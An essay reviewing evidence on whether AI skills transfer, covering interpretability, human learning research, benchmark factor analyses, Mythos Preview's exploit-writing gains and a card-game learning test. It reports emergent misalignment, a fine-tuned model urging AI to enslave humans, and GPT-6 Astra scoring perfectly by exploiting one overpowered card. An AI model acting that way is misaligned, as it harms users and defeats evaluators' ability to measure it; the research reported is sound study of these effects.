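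The overlap is far from complete, but it counts against the idea that each skill has its own separate part of the network. It doesn't show that the models learned the same thing, because two kinds of training can push the same weight in opposite directions. *Sparsity Curse* found that the directions of updates from different RL runs did not line up, whereas those from SFT did. As with the parity puzzles, different skills may use the same weights without having much in common.

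### Neurons with one main job

Some recent work suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers who study the insides of networks have long assumed. The usual view is that neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a network's activity into more interpretable pieces.

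A neuron with only one function can still contribute to several skills, because that function is usually much narrower than a skill. A neuron that responded only to amounts of money, for example, might help the model haggle over a bicycle, check an invoice and solve the problem about pencils. Training that improved how the model used this neuron could affect all three.

Tidy neurons would support the separate-skills view only if different tasks also used different neurons. Researchers can test this by switching off the neurons that matter most for one task and measuring which other tasks the network then does worse on. Tidy neurons would make the results easier to interpret, because an experimenter could say what the shared neurons do. In the parity networks, by contrast, two unrelated skills used the same neurons for no reason related to the tasks.

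### Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Evidence that narrow training can affect parts of a model that different skills share comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics, health or the future of AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

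A control experiment showed that the insecure code alone doesn't explain the broad misalignment. Its examples had the same kind of code, but the user requested it for a computer security class, and the model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its user in the original set and helping in the control. Training on the original set seems to have strengthened something like a general tendency to act against the user's interests, which then affected conversations unrelated to programming.

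In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers later identified a plausible candidate for the shared part, a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

This result is hard to explain if skills are wholly separate, because training on code should then have changed only how the model writes code. But it concerns the model's disposition more than its ability. GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines on request, and the training made it more likely to write them unasked. A person who becomes dishonest at work may also become dishonest at home without getting better at anything. A model could likewise show the same character in everything it does and still need separate training to use Excel and to browse the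 web.

The distinction isn't sharp, because some dispositions raise scores. A model that tends to check its answers, or to look up the rules before acting, can succeed at tasks it previously failed. Mehta and Chen's model read the relevant e-mail more often after training on other office tasks, and did better as a result. Habits like these could spread as widely as the bad conduct did, but they would help only where the model already had the knowledge to use them.

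## What correlated scores show about general ability, in people and in models

People can make very narrow gains and still have something like a general ability. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an undergraduate, S.F., who spent about an hour a day, several days a week, listening to random digits and repeating them back at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. His span rose from an ordinary seven or so digits to almost 80 after 20 months. S.F. was a keen runner, and he had learned to group digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. But when the researchers tested him on letters after three months of practice, he could recall only about six.

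People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles that seem to have little in common. S.F.'s training doesn't contradict this, even though he needed separate practice for digits and letters. It raised his score on one test without changing whatever makes most people's scores rise and fall together, so his digit span no longer indicated his other abilities. Similarly, a language model's large gain on one task doesn't rule out a general ability, though some people infer from such gains that AI capability consists of separate skills.

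### How far training spreads in people

Thorndike and Woodworth reported some of the earliest transfer experiments in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one, people practised judging the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it, then judged other shapes and larger areas. They had improved at these too, but only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, which is essentially the shared-parts view. For instance, someone who has learned to correct a habit of guessing too high can make the same correction for a triangle.

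Later researchers hoped to find an element that nearly all thinking shares. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was a promising candidate because people with better working memory also tend to reason better. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 experimental comparisons in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. Training made people better at similar memory tasks. But compared with groups that had done some other activity, the trained groups showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

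*Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Au et al., 2015) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It combined 20 studies of one popular working-memory exercise and found a gain on reasoning tests equivalent to 3 or 4 IQ points. The dispute is partly about comparison groups, because people who expect training to work may try harder on the second test. Even a gain of 3 or 4 points is small given how closely working memory and reasoning are correlated across people. A correlation between two abilities is therefore a poor guide to how much training one will improve the other.

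School has broader effects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Some of the data came from reforms that raised the school leaving age, so the gain can't just reflect clever children choosing to stay on.

However, an IQ score combines scores from several kinds of question, so it can rise without any change in general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using data from about 1,100 Scots who took one test at 11 and a range of tests at 70. Education seemed to have improved particular skills directly, without raising general ability. If language models are similar, training on thousands of tasks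 could raise scores on nearly every test and still not produce the generalisation that Amodei expects.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, underlay them all. Researchers measure this pattern using the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that this component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people. He distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which psychologists still dispute.

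In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Suppose that the mind has $N$ independent elements, such as facts, habits and small procedures, and that people differ in how strong each element is. Test A uses a random share $p$ of the elements, test B uses a random share $q$, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements it uses. If each element has a variance of 1 across people, the two scores have variances of $pN$ and $qN$, because the variances of independent quantities add up. On average, the tests have $pqN$ elements in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so the covariance is also $pqN$. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together:

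$$r_{AB} = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If two tests each use half of 1,000 elements, they share about 250 elements and correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. If each test uses only a tenth, they correlate at 0.1.

Nothing in this calculation is a general ability, but the results look as if there were one. Since $\sqrt{pq}$ is $\sqrt{p}$ times $\sqrt{q}$, the correlations are exactly what we would see if every test measured one common ability, and measured it better the more elements it used. For $k$ tests that all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component accounts for

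$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

of the variation. Ten tests that each use half the elements would therefore have a first component of 55%, which falls within Krakauer's range for people.

Thomson's model also suggests roughly how much training should transfer. If practice on test A improved all of its elements equally, test B would gain a fraction $q$ as much, because it uses that fraction of them. Two tests that each used half the elements would show 50% transfer. But practice might strengthen only a few of test A's elements, or add one that test B doesn't use, such as S.F.'s running times. Transfer could then be almost zero even if the tests were well correlated.

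A general factor can arise in other ways without a single ability. In one that Krakauer mentions, abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then adds to that vocabulary.

### General factors in benchmark scores

Language models' scores are at least as strongly correlated as people's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation and was strongly related to all ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analysed another collection of results and found one factor that accounted for almost 70% of the variation, and at most two others that were larger than expected from random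 data.

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Its methods notes swap these figures, presumably by mistake.) A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank on a maths test nearly as well as its rank on another maths test does. On Thomson's account, two benchmarks that correlate at 0.68 would each have to use about two-thirds of all the elements. That seems a lot for tests of such different subjects, so something else may be raising the correlation.

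In a broader set of scores, Epoch AI found a first component that accounted for about half the variation. Very different tests had similar weights in it, including GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science, and Aider Polyglot, on programming. The exact share is uncertain because many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar results.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of multi-step work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for visual tests and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

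The factors researchers find depend on which tests they include. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) covered 100 models and 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a set of safety tests, and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with harmful requests such as writing a phishing e-mail, were closely related to the safety dimension and only weakly to reasoning. But scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes usually classed as a safety benchmark, were related mostly to reasoning. A model can fail BBQ questions by misidentifying who did what.

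Even a factor that looks general may cover only part of what models can do. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. This factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so a model's creativity on these tests depends on more than its reasoning ability.

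The choice of models matters too, because factor analysis can detect only abilities in which test-takers differ. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that an ability won't appear as a factor if almost every model in the sample has it or almost every model lacks it. If all the models can write grammatical English, for example, grammar won't show up, however important it is. They think studies have found one, two or three factors because they sampled different models and used a narrow choice of tests.

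Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The best structure overall had a general factor and an independent factor for each benchmark. Without the general factor, it predicted individual answers almost as well but fit the pattern of correlations clearly worse. The general factor is therefore useful for describing the scores, but each benchmark also measures something of its own.

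### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world in which models' scores would be correlated. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs a model's performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each ability. They do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so each new model is better across the board. These worlds correspond closely to the general-competence and separate-skills views, respectively.

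Test scores could correlate even if the skills they measure are separate. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Similarly, newer models beat older ones on almost every test, so scores on different tests correlate across models.

Suppose that chemistry and online shopping have no skills in common. Half the models in a sample are old and average 30 points on each test. The other half are new and average 70, because developers bought more training data for both subjects. Within each half, scores have a standard deviation of 10, and models that are good at chemistry are no better than the rest at shopping. The difference between old and new models adds a variance of $20^2 = 400$ to each score, while the differences within each half add $10^2 = 100$. Across the whole sample, the correlation is

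$$\frac{400}{400 + 100} = 0.8$$

even though neither skill does anything for the other. If we compared only models from the same half, the correlation would be zero.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from real scores. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he instead measured how far each model was above or below the usual score for its release date, that share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So newer models beating older ones explains some of the general factor, but probably not most of it, at least in this small sample.

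Even after adjusting for release date, models' scores could be correlated without a general ability behind them. Two models released in the same month may come from developers with very different budgets. If the richer developer buys more data for every subject, its model will do better on every test.

Krakauer also used four benchmarks to look for changes over time. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. Its share was 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models became more specialised as developers began training them to reason at length.

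Models may well have become more specialised, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so even if their scores were random, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation, and around 60% on average. Some older benchmarks had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, which would weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities hadn't changed.

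Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between the benchmarks became negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that the general factor had been hiding trade-offs between abilities. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so after its removal a model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, others must be low. With five benchmarks, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25. The 0.59 correlation that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond, the two tests of difficult reasoning, is more informative.

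### Size as a common cause

Models also differ in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in this kind of analysis largely reflects a model's number of parameters. When his method includes size in the analysis, the dominant factor disappears, and the remaining abilities predict scores on new benchmarks better than those a rival method extracts from benchmark scores without separating out the effect of size. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in their leaderboard scores to size.

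If a larger model is better at everything, size might be raising a single underlying ability, as in a deep world, or it might be giving the network room for more separate skills. In the quantization model that Michaud and colleagues proposed, for example, a bigger network learns more units, so its scores would rise on most tests even if no unit helped with any other. On that account, training a model on one task might do nothing for the rest, even though making the model bigger can improve them all.

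Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues point out that thousands of entries therefore provide much less independent evidence than thousands of people would. If one base model was trained on more maths and code than another, all of its copies might do better at both. The scores would then be correlated because of decisions a developer made once, when training the base model.

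### What the Claude component adds

Anthropic had focused on training models to write code and do computer work on their own. It had not made a similar effort in advanced maths, and its models at the time were not exceptional at it. Epoch AI takes this as "a bit of evidence" for a contingent world, because if Anthropic could only have raised one general ability, its models would have been better in both areas.

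The Claude component is stronger evidence against a purely deep world than for a purely contingent one. If one ability determined every score, no developer could give its models a distinctive profile. But if improving each ability took unrelated work, we might expect several developers' models to have profiles as distinctive as Anthropic's, since developers have different priorities. Only one such pattern was large enough to distinguish from noise. The shared-parts view fits this fairly well, because work on one kind of task would improve similar tasks most and distant ones least. The result comes from fairly old models, though, and Claude Opus 4 is among the newest Claude models included.

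Forecasts would differ greatly between the two worlds. In a contingent world, models could keep improving at everything only while developers could fund training on everything. As Epoch AI puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." In a deep world, spending on coding would also improve models in fields nobody had trained them for.

Epoch AI returned to the problem in August 2026 with *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, which suggests that much of the common improvement might come from models reasoning coherently over longer stretches of text. This ability would help with a long proof, a large program or a complicated purchase. It would be a single component that nearly every difficult task uses, so it could look very much like general intelligence in a table of scores.

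### Tests that nobody trained for

Epoch AI proposes distinguishing the two worlds by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not seen in training. In a deep world, models with high general scores should also do well on it. In a contingent world, they should have little advantage, since no developer would have worked on that ability.

Such a benchmark is hard to find because developers don't publish most of their training data, so outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model. A puzzle that looks strange to us may closely resemble thousands of generated training problems. People also tend to pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the best-known unusual tests may make general ability seem to carry over less well than it does. And stronger models may score higher just because they format their answers better.

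One candidate, *WeirdML*, was already in Epoch AI's data. In it, models design and train small machine-learning systems for deliberately odd datasets. Its weight in the first component was 0.26, close to the highest weight of 0.30, so models with high general scores also tended to do well on it. But the tasks involve programming, which developers train for heavily, so only the datasets are unusual.

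Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. In the second test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking the empty ones. In the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. That seems to support a deep world, but with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Descriptions of all three tests are also easy to find in the kind of text that models learn from.

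By contrast, the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with models' general average, although in people the test is one of the best single measures of general intelligence. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, was 0.87 across six models. Models may therefore have an ability to solve visual puzzles that is largely separate from whatever raises their other scores.

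Much of the problem may be with reading images, though. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when it was also given a text description of the same information. People, by contrast, did better with images on the matrices, solving about 81% of the image version and only 43 to 44% of the text version. So a general factor in models needn't be the same as the one in people, even if it accounts for a similar share of the variation in scores.

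Games offer another way to test models on tasks that developers don't train for. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that nobody can prepare for it. Models have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that developers trained them on the game. This counts against an entirely contingent world, but it is compatible with the shared-parts view, because practice at similar games, or at searching through possible moves, could help.

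Results from a more obscure game are harder to interpret. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook and could take notes, but they barely improved from one attempt to the next. However, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 started with somewhat higher scores than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI concluded in July 2026 that models' abilities still depended a good deal on what they had trained on.

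By October, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in more than half of its attempts. The model had found and exploited one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned from the test. Finding the card takes some skill, perhaps a rather general one, but the perfect scores don't show that the model had mastered the rest of the game.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Willison reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A strong model can do very well at unfamiliar games, although we can't tell how much OpenAI had trained it on similar ones. The difference between the scores shows how much the surrounding software can affect a model's apparent ability, even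 with the same weights.

### Predicting scores from a list of abilities

Factor analysis infers abilities from scores. The ADeLe Team instead start with a list of 18 abilities, including attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. They rate how much of each ability a question requires and measure how often a model succeeds at each level, which gives a profile of the model's abilities. Suppose a tax question requires level 4 quantitative reasoning and level 2 knowledge of the social sciences. A model that rarely succeeds above level 3 in quantitative reasoning will probably get it wrong, however well it scores on knowledge of the social sciences.

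Benchmark scores may also be correlated because many benchmarks seem to test abilities other than the ones they are named for. Nine of 14 benchmarks scored zero on the team's measure of how well a benchmark's actual demands match its stated purpose. Two benchmarks meant to test different subjects may therefore require much the same abilities, in which case a correlation between their scores would not show that the subjects themselves have anything in common.

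Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the results, published in *Nature* in April. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama. They measured how often their predictor ranked a question that the model got right above one that it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored between 0.78 and 0.88, depending on the model, on new questions from tasks it had learned from, and between 0.73 and 0.85 on tasks it had not learned from.

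The small drop on new tasks fits the shared-parts view because it suggests that a fairly short list of demands applies to many kinds of task. The ADeLe Team also argue that several abilities predict results better than any single scale. But hard questions tend to be demanding in several ways at once, so some of the predictive success may come from overall difficulty. Predictions could also be good in a strictly contingent world if developers had trained the models on everything in the tests. The "unseen" tasks were new to the program that made the predictions, but the models may have been trained on many similar ones.

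## Disputed capability gains in frontier models

Developers of the leading models keep most of their training data secret, so when a model suddenly becomes much better at something, people can agree on its scores and still disagree about the cause. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because it was so good at computer security, Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organisations, to let them fix their software before anyone else had such a tool.

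### Two explanations of Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model was much better than earlier ones at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

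Mythos Preview's developers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, this is a very large case of positive transfer, and it happened in a leading model rather than a small experimental one.

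Beren Millidge, who had earlier compared current training to expert systems, soon offered another explanation. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on security tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) almost perfectly, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had most of the necessary environments from training its models to program. Millidge has no inside information and calls his post highly speculative.

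The two explanations may conflict less than they seem. Anthropic said only that it did not "explicitly" train the model for "these capabilities", which in context means finding and exploiting serious flaws. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* turned this into the broader claim that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic could have trained the model to repair flaws, for example, without setting out to teach it to exploit them. But if Millidge is right that the training included many attack tasks, Anthropic's statement is at best very misleading.

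### What the security scores show

We would expect a general improvement to raise Mythos Preview's scores in many areas, including programming and security, and targeted training to raise its security scores far more than the rest.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) suggests a larger lead for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it reached the highest level of success on 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model using the same software reached that level on any. On ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared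 with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview also improved outside security. According to the newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of benchmark, had followed a clear trend until Mythos Preview rose above it. The post calls this unsurprising because the model is larger than its predecessors. Millidge also thinks its size brought broad but modest gains. On his reading of the published scores, it improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, which he takes as some evidence of targeted training. But general improvement could produce much the same order, because security work is mostly programming, and we would expect better programming to help it more than, say, medicine.

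General improvement could even produce a sudden jump in exploit success, because an exploit can take many steps and fail if any of them goes wrong. As with long maths problems, a model that becomes somewhat more reliable at each step can go from almost never succeeding to succeeding often. A test of single steps would show a much smaller gain.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* fits this pattern. The institute, a British government body, found "continued improvement" on security puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated multi-step attacks. But training on long security tasks could also have produced this result.

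One detail in Epoch AI's review supports Millidge's emphasis on the later stages of training. Some early comparisons used a copy of Mythos Preview saved before Anthropic finished the model, which was about as good at security as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic provided in April was much better. The two versions probably had the same first stage of training, so the model's size can't explain the difference. Later training must have made the April version better at security, but the improvement could have come from more practice at ordinary programming.

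Finding flaws is a separate ability from exploiting them, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered the organisations in its programme up to $100 million in free use, so much of the increase may have come from searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a very thoroughly checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. We can't learn much from this about the cause of any improvement, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room for either kind of training to show an effect.

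Later models haven't settled the question either. Willison reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. These scores may reflect general improvement, or OpenAI may have trained the model on security tasks after those benchmarks began attracting attention. Millidge predicted that open models could probably match Mythos Preview within a year, because he thought the main constraint was training environments rather than size. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model roughly matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on security. That would be around the time Mythos Preview was announced, so his forecast looks good, but open models had also improved in general over those months.

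Anthropic could settle the dispute by training a second copy of the same starting model without any security tasks and comparing the two. Publishing a list of its training environments would also help. Outsiders can't do either, and more benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, because nearly any pattern of scores is consistent with each explanation under some assumed mixture of training.

But neither explanation fits a strict separate-skills view. Millidge thinks the model could learn from security tasks only because it could already program well enough to succeed at some of them. So even on his account, the gain in security depended on earlier training in programming. The explanations differ over whether security also needed its own training. If it did, the case looks much like the string-function experiments, in which a model had to know the basic functions before it could learn to combine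 them.

### Tasks that are hard to check

A program can usually check whether an exploit works, whether a mathematical proof in a formal language is valid, and whether a solution to a small programming task is correct. Nobody has an equally good check for a legal strategy or a research plan. If models improved only where developers have automatic checks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would be the obvious explanation, and the skills it taught would seem to transfer badly.

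METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person. On its original tasks, that length doubled every four months for the best models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. The models still improved exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

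In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) replies that AI can be worse at a task and still be improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than 1,000 arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and a model does well if its scores are close to theirs. Models have improved steadily on it for three years, and if the trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a test of designing efficient AI experiments, on which progress sped up around the start of 2026.

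His most striking example comes from law. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. The two figures come from separate leaderboards, one of them labelled version 1, so the test may have changed in between. A model can also improve a lot and still score zero if it has to get everything in a long task right.

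The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes this problem in research. Its author asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce the same research. A finer measure showed a trend years before the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The first models' attempts were so bad that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task itself would have looked impossible to check. METR's researchers may similarly have seen no useful tests from models that were getting closer to producing one.

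Todd argues that models generalise from tasks that are easy to check to ones that are harder to check, but the rising scores he cites don't establish this. Measuring progress at judging arguments required expert scores, and a developer could use similar scores as training rewards. Law firms are also attractive customers, so developers have good reason to buy legal training tasks. The rising scores, like correlated benchmark scores, could come from broad transfer or from spending on training in many areas.

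The experiments on transfer give Todd only limited support. In *Where and What to Reward?*, models trained on maths with an automatic checker achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement in open-ended writing than models trained on open-ended requests. Todd himself thinks creative writing, conceptual reasoning and choosing research problems may be improving more slowly than average.

Even if Todd is right about rapid progress, the gap between scores on checkable and open-ended tasks could grow. Suppose models' scores rise from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 40% on open-ended ones. The gap grows from 30 points to 50, even though the score on open-ended tasks quadruples.

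People also disagree about where the progress will stop. In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord responded to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about models doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. Ord expects models to level off at a lower standard on tasks that are hard to check. This could happen if, for instance, rewards came only from human judges who could no longer tell which of two good answers was better. Todd's trends can't rule this out, because a curve that will level off in 2028 may look the same in 2026 as one that won't.

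### Simulation and real work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, thinks the main obstacle is that most work is hard to simulate. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor stays still and is easy to imitate. The robotics company Figure trained a robot this way, and it could walk in the real world without adjustments. Hammering is much harder to simulate because the hammer moves in the hand in complicated ways. A small error in the simulation can teach a robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

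As with walking, practice at programming in a training environment carries over to real work, because a Python program follows the same rules there as it does in a company. But most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doesn't expect other professions to face the massive disruption that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

His explanation covers cases that ease of checking doesn't explain. The haggling model's reward was simple to calculate from the final price, but the seller was simulated. A real seller might take offence at a very low offer and refuse to continue, and a model that had learned to open with one would then do worse. Developers could check results perfectly and still train a skill that doesn't transfer to real work.

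Lee's argument is weaker if models learn habits in simulations that are useful even where the simulation is wrong. For example, Mehta and Chen's model learned to look up the rules before acting, which should help in a real office too.

Slow change in a profession may also have little to do with model capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. A law firm might take years to reorganise its work around a model that was already good enough, and the delay would not be evidence for or against transfer.

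Tests on real work avoid this problem and suggest that a substantial gap remains. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, including designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In a later round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index. The tasks come from a single small organisation, but they at least require a model to work out for itself what the job involves.

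### Learning a board game from practice

People who start a job below standard usually improve as they do it. Patel's argument from the labs' spending depends on the premise that models can't do this. A high score on a trained task is almost no evidence for or against that premise, since outsiders don't know how much practice the model had. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a more direct test because it gives a model a known amount of practice and measures the improvement.

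In the standard test, a model plays the opening part of the card game ten times. It can use the first eight playthroughs to explore and take notes, and its score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives. To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs the model with only two playthroughs, both of which count:

$$\text{learning score} = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

Here $S_{10}$ is the score with eight practice playthroughs and $S_2$ is the score without them. A model that scores 12 with practice and 9 without has a learning score of 3. The subtraction removes whatever the model could already do, including anything it had learned from similar games in training. The learning score is close to what Chollet defines as intelligence, the skill gained from a given amount of experience.

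In July 2026, Epoch AI looked into why models gained almost nothing from practice at a card game. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight rounds, not much better than the five or so expected from random play. They didn't correct this no matter how often they played. They also tried few kinds of deck, even though the best deck might achieve twice as much as the worst.

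Some of the models' trouble was in using knowledge rather than acquiring it. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

The results changed quickly. By October, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and that other leading models had gained two or three. By December, three models could improve substantially over ten playthroughs, according to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. They were Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, and they improved almost as much as people did. This wasn't a repeat of GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores, because Epoch AI had by then banned the card behind them. (The best human player had relied on the same card.)

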